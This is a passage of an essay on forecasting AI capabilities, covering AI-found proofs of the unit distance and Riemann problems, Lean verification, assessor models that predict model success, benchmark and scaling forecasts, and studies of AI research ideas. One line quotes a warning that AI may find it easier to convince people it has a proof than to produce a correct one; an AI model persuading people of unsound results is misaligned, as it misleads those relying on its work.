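Experts also misjudged the date. On 16 April, Bloom listed ten Erdős problems, including this one, to show that Erdős problems were not all easy. He believed AI would eventually make progress on at least a couple of them, but did not expect it within a month. That month, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quoted Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, as saying that AI models were good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit". Tao was right about how AI would be used, since OpenAI's model found the disproof while working through a collection of Erdős problems. But this problem was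 much harder than "low-hanging fruit" suggests.

The most interesting failure was in predicting the method, because some experts had considered parts of it. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from a varying family of number systems of limited size. He thought of letting the size grow, but found the idea "very scary" because such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail. Sawin explains that a sensible test would also have discouraged people, because replacing the Gaussian integers with any one larger system and repeating Erdős's argument gives the same bound. Trying three or four systems would have suggested that the choice doesn't matter. The improvement appears only when the size of the system grows along with the set of points.

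Melanie Matchett Wood believes the mathematicians who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample themselves if they had gathered a month earlier to look for one and had spent as long searching as they spent reading the model's solution. But without the model's proof, nobody had a reason to bring them together. If she is right, the experts missed the counterexample more because they didn't predict that one existed than because they couldn't construct it.

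### Measuring surprise in hints

In the companion paper, Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, proposes a measure of how hard a proof is to find. In his thought experiment, experts receive a sequence of hints, written as compactly as possible, until they can reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits and the experts then need time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. The 2^k term reflects that experts without the hints could try every possible sequence of k bits. For a proof that needs 20 bits of hints, they would have to search about a million sequences, which is too many for a human but might be feasible for a machine.

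The first hint for the unit distance problem would be to look for a counterexample. Gowers argues that this hint is worth more than one bit, even though there are only two options, a proof and a counterexample, because he had thought a little about the problem and had never considered disproving it. A standard measure of surprise is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the expert gave the event. For an expert who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, the hint would be worth about 4.3 bits.

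The next hint would be to go back to Erdős's grid and generalise it. Sawin suggested a third hint, to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. He thought this would help a lot but probably wouldn't reduce the rest to an exercise. Each hint is a partial content forecast, and the third is close to the idea itself. Gowers has the impression that the whole sequence of hints is fairly short. He guesses, admitting that this is wild speculation, that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof of a related Erdős conjecture would have needed a much longer one.

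Gowers's view of AI also depended heavily on whether the model had proved or disproved Erdős's bound. On a video call, he misunderstood the news and thought it was a proof, and he spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer trying many constructions and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. Even so, he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

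The Algorithmic Bridge reports that less than two months later, on 10 July, the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known 50-year-old problem about networks. Ten days after that, Alpöge announced that an Anthropic model had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture.

### Forecasts of the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the number of primes up to X differs from a smooth estimate. It states that every zero, apart from some well-understood ones, has real part 1/2. This is equivalent to saying that the error in the estimate is never much larger than √X. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the conclusion of Alpöge's proof surprised nobody, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. The date of the proof did surprise people. Zvi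 Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, collects several of the forecasts below.

| When | Forecaster | Date given for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Matt Schwartz, in a bet | By the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | 2040s |
| July 2026 | Myk, in a story | 21 November 2026 |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | "maybe 2050" |
| November 2026, just before the announcement | Metaculus | 2035 |

Metaculus is a website that pools the public's forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that many of its users rarely update their numbers, so the date they would have given if asked that week was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. Professional forecasters did better, but still not well: Understanding AI reports that superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) gave a 10% chance that another of the Millennium Prize Problems would be solved by the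 end of the year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

Tao made his remark 35 days before the announcement, and accounts of it differ. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that he said a solution could not be expected *before* 2050. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he said humans and AI might manage it *by* 2050. The "maybe" in his quoted words suggests that he meant 2050 as a rough guess, not a limit. He expected people and machines to find a proof together, and thought it would need a new kind of AI and new mathematics. In March he had told an interviewer that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that solving them will require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant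 areas. He foresaw the collaboration but greatly overestimated how long it would take.

The news of the previous few months had been mixed. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result about prime numbers in the attempt. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* concluded that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. Then on 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay away from one edge of the region where they could lie. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told the Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime. An evaluator who took the proof as a sign of what AI could now do should probably have forecast a much earlier date for a proof of the full hypothesis.

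Claude's own forecast was the most confident and the worst. It gave a 0.05% chance that this level of effort would produce a proof within 40 days, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Forty days is also the time from 6 October, when Alpöge's timeline begins, to the breakthrough on 15 November. If the Metaculus date of 2035 meant a 50% chance of a proof by then, spread evenly over time, each 40-day period would have had a chance of a little under 1%, more than 15 times Claude's figure. Claude later identified its biggest mistake as not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. That possibility would have been a good reason to raise the number, but overlooking it doesn't explain why Claude was so far below this crude baseline.

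The few correct forecasts are hard to learn from. Schwartz won $200 from Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who later checked the unit distance proof, in a bet that had six weeks left to run. Litt had accepted even odds two years ahead, and Mowshowitz thinks he could easily have hedged the bet. Myk's date matched the day on which other mathematicians certified the proof, but with enough people naming dates, somebody was likely to be right. The date also appeared in a comic story in which the proof fits in a tweet, rather than the 17 million lines of the real one, and AI soon afterwards overturns Gödel's theorems.

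An earlier guess by the founders of Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, was also much closer than the experts'. *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem* includes a rough transcript in which one of them suggests "maybe 2029" for the Riemann hypothesis. People building these systems may have had better reasons for optimism than Myk did, though they also had a product to promote.

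After the announcement, forecasters may have overcorrected. Within a week, traders in real-money markets raised their odds that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% was too low but called the jump an overreaction.

### What Alpöge chose and what Claude supplied

Alpöge chose the approach. He says in a four-page note that he began from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. Stepanov constructed a function with a repeated zero at every point he wanted to count. The function's degree limits how many zeros it can have, and so limits the number of points. Stepanov's method tests for repeated zeros by taking derivatives. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that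 this does not work for whole numbers.

Alpöge and Claude had already combined two ideas in a simplified problem, and Alpöge steered the work towards a setting where the same combination might solve the real problem. This led them to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link serves the same purpose as one more repetition of a zero. Claude then suggested a chain of √X links for a weighted count of the primes up to X.

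Alpöge cites this as one of tens of steps by Claude that left him in awe, though he also asks, in brackets, what else the length could have been. The choice looks natural in hindsight, since √X is the size of the error that the hypothesis allows, but Alpöge hadn't made it himself.

His decision to pursue a Stepanov-style argument was in effect a good forecast of the kind of proof to expect. He could not forecast the details, and he still had not mastered them when he published. In his note, he warns that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he also admitted to a limited command of higher-rank automorphic forms, which the proof uses. In a news report excerpted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared him and Claude to a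 skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

### How Lean confirmed the proof

Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes the Curry–Howard correspondence, the principle behind Lean. Each mathematical statement corresponds to a type, which describes what kind of thing a program produces, and each proof corresponds to a program of that type. Checking the proof then means checking that the program has the right type. A fairly small piece of software called the kernel can do this one step at a time, without anyone having to judge whether the approach is promising.

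A mathematician still has to check that the program proves the right statement, because someone could define the zeta function wrongly or slip in the hypothesis as an assumption. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describes how reviewers ruled out both errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that other people had written in Mathlib, Lean's main library, before the proof existed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

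The checking software could also have contained errors, so reviewers used several checkers. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. The reviewers also ran the checks on an inert export of the files, in case the originals contained malicious code. On 21 November, one day after Alpöge's announcement, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof.

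The unit distance disproof had a more traditional check. Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, read it and soon convinced himself that it was right. Victor Wang, who also co-wrote the companion paper, suspects that people would have been less willing to check a longer argument. Later, *Beyond the Library* (2026) formalized the disproof in 14,831 lines of Lean, assuming two older theorems. The Riemann proof is more than 1,000 times longer and assumes only Lean's axioms. Human referees could not have checked it. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages plus computer calculations, and after years of work its referees were unable to certify all of it.

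### What checking without anticipation secures

The check establishes that the theorem is true without anyone having to foresee the proof, follow it or trust Claude's honesty. It also covers all of the zeta function's infinitely many zeros, so distribution shift is not a concern. Thousands of games with KataGo, by contrast, had not ruled out a loss to an unfamiliar opponent.

Mathematics allows this because a theorem can be stated before it is proved, and checking a proof is mechanical even when finding one is not. *The Mathematician at the Wall* points out that in any sufficiently rich theory, a program can always tell whether a text is a valid proof, but no program can tell for every statement whether a proof exists. This may be part of why the forecast dates were so poor, since Lean can recognise a finished proof but cannot show how close a search is to finding one.

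Most other work lacks one or both of these features. The Hindustan Times points out that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, so software could not certify an unexplained answer there. Researchers can still test a new drug in patients, but evidence from a sample of people can't guarantee how the drug will affect everyone. Even within mathematics, people will often read AI arguments in ordinary prose. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

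The certificate also doesn't show how the model behaves elsewhere, including how often it would prove other theorems. OpenAI verified the first solution to the unit distance problem before it measured how often its models could solve the problem with varying amounts of computing. An evaluator can estimate that rate by running the system, but whether a particular proof is correct is a separate question.

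Finally, a proof can be certified without helping anyone understand the result. For centuries, mathematicians had read proofs both to check results and to understand them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the Riemann proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge but said that proof and understanding are now clearly separate things.

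### How much of the content was familiar

One reply is that the outputs were less novel than they seemed, because the models mostly recombined ideas that people already had. This reply is strong for the unit distance disproof. According to the companion paper, the proof's main ingredients come from earlier work by Golod and Shafarevich, by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Researchers had already used similar towers of number systems to design error-correcting codes. One new ingredient, according to the paper, was to let the size of the number system grow without limit when counting numbers of length 1. Bloom calls the result a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid.

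But a proof can be hard to predict even when its methods are familiar. Bloom says a human would have needed time to spend on the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, faith in other number systems, and enough knowledge of class field theory to see that the required systems exist. Few people had all four. Tsimerman, who had tried the problem, warns that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious. Shankar considers the argument very human in style but still credits the model with original and ingenious ideas.

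The disproof was also easy to understand. The companion paper gives a complete proof in a few pages, and mathematicians soon built on it. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) cites an explicit bound and a "digestion" of the constructions that Tao posted on 3 July.

Experts don't yet know how much of the Riemann proof is new. Keating says that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof used many things that people had toyed with but had not managed to put together. At first glance, he thinks the proof by Alpöge and Claude uses "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much is a conceptual breakthrough and how much is existing technique. Tao said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it so far and compared the approach to strip-mining.

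SBS News' *160년 난제 리만 가설마저 풀어낸 AI…인간 수학자는 번역가로 전락할까* (2026) breaks the files down by subject. Arithmetic and algebraic geometry make up 23% of the total size, representation theory 18%, and algebra and combinatorics 17%. Analytic number theory, the traditional home of the problem, makes up only 0.5%. The breakdown supports the view that the proof came from an unexpected direction, but it is weak evidence about new ideas. The proof depends only on Mathlib, so the files had to include in full any established theory that Mathlib lacked. Geometry's large share could therefore mean either that the key insight is there or that the library had a gap.

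Alpöge says the code "is full of garbage", and he expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods. Until mathematicians separate the essential steps from the rest, nobody can say how many hints an expert would have needed to find them.

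## Predicting whether a model will succeed without solving the task

Famous conjectures are hard to forecast partly because each one is unique. Most questions that people ask a model resemble thousands of others, so an evaluator can forecast whether the model will answer a new question correctly from its record on similar ones. The simplest method uses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. If a model gets 80% of a benchmark right, the evaluator forecasts an 80% chance that it will get another question of the same sort right. This method is well calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it gives every question the same chance, regardless of difficulty.

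Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to tell such questions apart by rating every question and every model on the same scales. *Nature* published a later version in April 2026 (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). Its supplement reviews evidence that people are bad at predicting whether a model will succeed without help. In an online challenge by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, people did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. Vafa and colleagues found that people who had already used a model tended to expect too much of it.

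### Rating the questions

Eleven of the 18 scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences, and two cover features that make a question harder without calling for more skill or knowledge. Those two are volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need, and atypicality, which reflects how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks or online. A puzzle about somebody's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate number gives the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

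The levels run from 0 to "5 or above", and the researchers tied them to human performance. At level 3, a random group should need about 1,000 people to have a 95% chance that at least one of them answers the question correctly, which means that about 3 people in 1,000 can answer it. At level 5, the group should need about 100,000 people. The researchers didn't assemble such groups, but used the definition as a rule of thumb when they wrote a description of each level, with three sample questions.

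GPT-4o then read each description with each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, reasoned step by step and chose a level. It could rate a question without being able to answer it. Five of the researchers also rated a sample by hand and discussed the cases where they disagreed most. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with theirs at 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

### Fitting a model's abilities

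A question that needs little scientific knowledge may still be hard because of its logic. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, the researchers therefore used only questions that were no more demanding on any other scale. At level 3, for example, they kept questions that rated 3 for natural science and no higher than 3 on every other scale. They calculated the share the model answered correctly at each level, then fitted a falling S-shaped curve, assuming that success drops to zero by a hypothetical level 20. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

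Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for natural science, calculated from 3,785 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions to the test would lower its score below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same.

Some claims about whether AI models can reason may contradict each other because they come from tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one.

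### A worked example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate prediction with a model that has four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question with corresponding demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Suppose the question asks for an obscure fact about chemistry. The supplement converts each gap (ability minus demand) into a chance of success with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)).

| Scale | Ability | Demand | Gap | Chance |
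|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Knowledge of natural science | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Verbal comprehension | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

The formula then combines the chances with a type of average. The version that ranked questions best takes the fourth root of each chance, averages the roots and raises the result to the fourth power. This gives 0.57 for this question, leaving out the chance of guessing.

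This forecast is too optimistic. Zhou and colleagues predict that the model will fail because its second ability is too low, and good reading comprehension can't make up for not knowing the chemistry. The lowest of the four chances, 0.12, is probably a better forecast. With all 18 scales in the average, a single shortfall counts for even less. Across 15 models, the formula's AUROC averaged 0.76, so it ranked questions fairly well, but its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average.

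The researchers' main method therefore learns from data how much each shortfall matters. For each model, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, on the questions' ratings and the model's record of right and wrong answers. They call a program that predicts another system's success an "assessor".

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

They compared this assessor with a small language model that they fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text, and with a random forest that used only an average of numerical codes for the question's words. The table gives each assessor's AUROC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate models.

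| Test questions | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks in the training data | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model at ranking questions, although training on them took four seconds instead of 300 hours. On new tasks, they did better than the fine-tuned model, especially in calibration, where their average error was about 2 percentage points, compared with 7.5.

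Microsoft says the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure closely matches the 2025 paper's AUROCs for those two models on *familiar* tasks, which were 0.88 and 0.87. If it comes from them, it does not mean 88% of the forecasts were right.

Predictions were worse for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the test included too few questions that o1 found extremely difficult. Much of the predictability came from superficial features. An assessor that used only volume, atypicality and the chance of guessing had an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks.

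The assessor makes its forecast before the model receives the new question, but only after the model has answered thousands of others. Each question had one correct answer, because the researchers left out tasks with several valid answers or long outputs. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well an assessor could predict the quality of a business plan.

### Tasks beyond the people who wrote the scales

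The definition of the levels does not work for tasks that no person can do. Level 10 would require a group of 10^10 people, which is more than the world's population of about 8 billion. The levels become guesswork long before level 10, because nobody can ask 100 million people a question to see whether one of them can answer it.

The researchers had trouble at much lower levels of difficulty. Some disagreements arose because a question was beyond the raters' expertise. They had very few good questions at level 5 or above, and the best models answered a fair share of those correctly. On some scales, the strongest models' estimated abilities were above 5, but these estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve because the scale does not distinguish between questions harder than level 5. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of descriptions to divide the hardest questions into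 levels from 5 to 10 and beyond.

More levels would help only if raters could tell which level a task belongs to, and that may require knowing a solution nobody has found. For example, the unit distance problem takes only school geometry to understand, but its solution uses class field theory. In April 2026, a rater could have seen that experts had failed to solve the problem for 80 years and put it at level 5 or above. Hard exam questions that o1 could answer were also at those levels, so an assessor would have had little basis for giving the problem a lower chance of being solved than those questions.

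The scales look most useful for tasks that some people can do but a particular evaluator can't. A hospital manager could use them to forecast whether a model will answer a specialist's question correctly, because specialists have answered many similar questions.

### PredictaBoard

An assessor can rank questions better than chance and still be too weak to rely on. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tests this by scoring a model and its assessor together. If the assessor were scored alone, it could get a perfect score on a model that always fails, because that model is perfectly predictable.

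The assessor may reject questions that it expects the model to get wrong, and the user decides what error rate to allow on the rest. The score is the share of all questions that the assessor can accept while staying within that limit. Suppose a model would answer 75 of 100 questions correctly, and the user allows errors on 10% of accepted questions. Rejecting questions at random would leave the error rate at about 25%. But if the assessor rejects 30 questions, 20 of which the model would have got wrong, only 5 of the remaining 70 answers are wrong, or about 7%. The assessor and model together then score at least 70%.

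Pacchiardi and colleagues required assessors to forecast a model's success without access to its answer. They paired 41 models with 12 simple assessors that used numerical summaries of the question's text, giving 492 pairs. Most assessors performed close to chance, and the best had AUROCs near 0.7. When the user tolerated errors on 20% of questions, the best pairs could accept a large share of the questions. At 10% that share dropped sharply, and at tolerances below 5% it was close to zero for every pair. Scores were also lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark absent from the assessors' training data.

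These results look much worse than those of Zhou and colleagues, but the difference may come largely from the choice of questions. PredictaBoard trained and tested its assessors on a single benchmark, whereas Zhou and colleagues mixed 20 benchmarks of varying difficulty. An assessor can do well on such a mixture just by recognising which benchmark a question resembles. This would explain why even the simple word codes scored 0.81 on familiar tasks but only 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, on new benchmarks. An evaluator who needs to know which of a hundred similar questions a model will get wrong should probably expect results closer to PredictaBoard's.

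### Forecasting benchmark scores

Forecasting a model's score on a whole benchmark differs from forecasting its success on a single question, because errors on individual questions can cancel out. But when the model does not exist yet, the forecaster also has to predict how fast AI will improve.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest that included MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that Google's Minerva reached 50.3% by June 2022, close to the score forecast for 2025. The forecasters' June 2022 prediction was 38 percentage points too low, only slightly better than assuming no change, which would have been 43 points too low.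 The Riemann forecasts later underestimated progress too.

Forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of that year. Most respondents worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
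|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. Its largest error was on Cybench. Some forecasters thought companies would be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores because these might attract scrutiny. A benchmark forecast therefore depends partly on what companies choose to report. Some people predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI thinks is the highest score theoretically possible.

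The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Their median forecasts of the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three related questions are weak evidence, but Epoch AI plausibly suggests that forecasters did worse because they had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from.

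### Extrapolating from smaller models

Developers have another source of evidence, because they can train small versions of a model before the large one. Researchers had described how performance improves with scale by 2020. The practice of using this to forecast a flagship model goes back to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, on a collection of the company's own code. It used models trained in the same way with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

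L = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the compute, b is negative and c is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of the loss above the floor. Four such increases, or 10,000 times the compute, would leave 0.8⁴ of it, or about 41%. OpenAI's forecast was very accurate.

Loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do, so OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. The method works only if smaller models succeed often enough for developers to estimate a rate, so it is least useful on problems that no existing model can solve.

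A trend can also reverse. In a test called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise based on its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, so extrapolating from them would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail, but it got nearly every question right.

Extrapolating over time is riskier than extrapolating over compute, because training methods change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used OpenAI's figures to calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each further improvement takes a larger increase in compute. A curve like the one for GPT-4 can correctly predict the effect of more compute under one training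 method without predicting the effect of a better method. Forecasters who rely on it can therefore fail to foresee a discovery, as Malthus did.

METR's time horizons show how quickly such errors grow. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first estimated a doubling every 7 months, and later a doubling about every 3.5 months for models from 2024 onwards. Over two years, the slower trend gives an 11-fold increase and the faster one more than a 100-fold increase. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no sign of the speed-up in one of four measures, which came from a benchmark that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, so a forecaster has to guess which trend a new task will follow.

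### Predicting test results before running the tests

A developer that publishes only its successful forecasts will look better at forecasting than it is. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes a more systematic test of developers' ability to forecast. The developer would use the results of an initial set of evaluations to predict the results of a second set before anyone runs it.

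Chan gives the example of a regulator deciding whether to license a model. The regulator writes new tests of the same general type as the developer's own but with more varied inputs. It describes them to the developer, who works in a monitored setting and cannot run them on the model. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed. The regulator then runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions. If the developer is right only about half the time, it probably doesn't understand how its earlier results generalise, and the regulator could ask for more testing or delay the release.

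Accuracy alone would not show how well a developer understands the model, though. If the model passes 95% of the tests, a developer who always predicts success will be right 95% of the time. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers would also reveal overconfidence.

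The incentives are harder to get right. A regulator might want to penalise a developer more for underestimating a dangerous ability than for overestimating it. But the developer could then protect itself by predicting that the model can do everything. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind the forecasts, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

Chan also raises the strong objection that a developer could run more tests instead of making predictions. That is clearly better for learning how the model behaves on those particular tests. But predictions are useful for situations that nobody can test in advance, because a developer who keeps misjudging new tests has little reason to trust its judgement about what users will encounter. This applies to how a model tends to behave as well as to what it can do. In the post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one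 of Zhou's co-authors hopes to extend the demand scales to such tendencies, and OpenAI has published pre-release forecasts of them based on replayed conversations.

Nobody yet knows whether developers differ enough in forecasting skill for a regulator to learn much from comparing them. Chan suggests developers start with private trials that vary how much time, information and compute the forecasters have. These trials would take little extra work, because developers already run the evaluations and would only need to write down their predictions first.

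## Predicting which research ideas will work

An evaluator can read an AI system's research idea and still not know whether it will work. Finding out requires running experiments, which can take weeks, so even a moderately accurate forecast would save a lot of effort.

### Rating ideas before anyone tries them

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one research idea each. A program built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same seven topics, which included safety and factual accuracy. All the ideas were for prompting techniques, which change a language model's instructions to get better answers.

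The program wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, but all except about 200 were near-duplicates. It ranked those 200 by comparing them in pairs. One group in the study was the program's top-ranked ideas, and another was AI ideas that Si had picked by hand.

The human and AI ideas followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them all in a uniform style to hide their source. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Then 79 researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, wrote 298 blind reviews with scores from 1 to 10.

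| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, program's choice | AI ideas, Si's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Novelty was the only measure on which both groups of AI ideas beat the human ideas in all three statistical tests. The human ideas were probably not their writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

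The reviewers also disagreed with each other a lot. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed with that sorting 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to a 2024 machine-learning conference, where reviewers could see experimental results. Two groups of experts who barely agree on which ideas are good can't both be forecasting well.

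### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or the program had written it. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and code.

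| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas on all four measures and finished behind on all four. Their final deficit could be due to chance, because it was not statistically significant on any measure when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further. That difference was significant on all four measures, and comparing each idea's score with its own earlier score removes much of the variation in quality between ideas.

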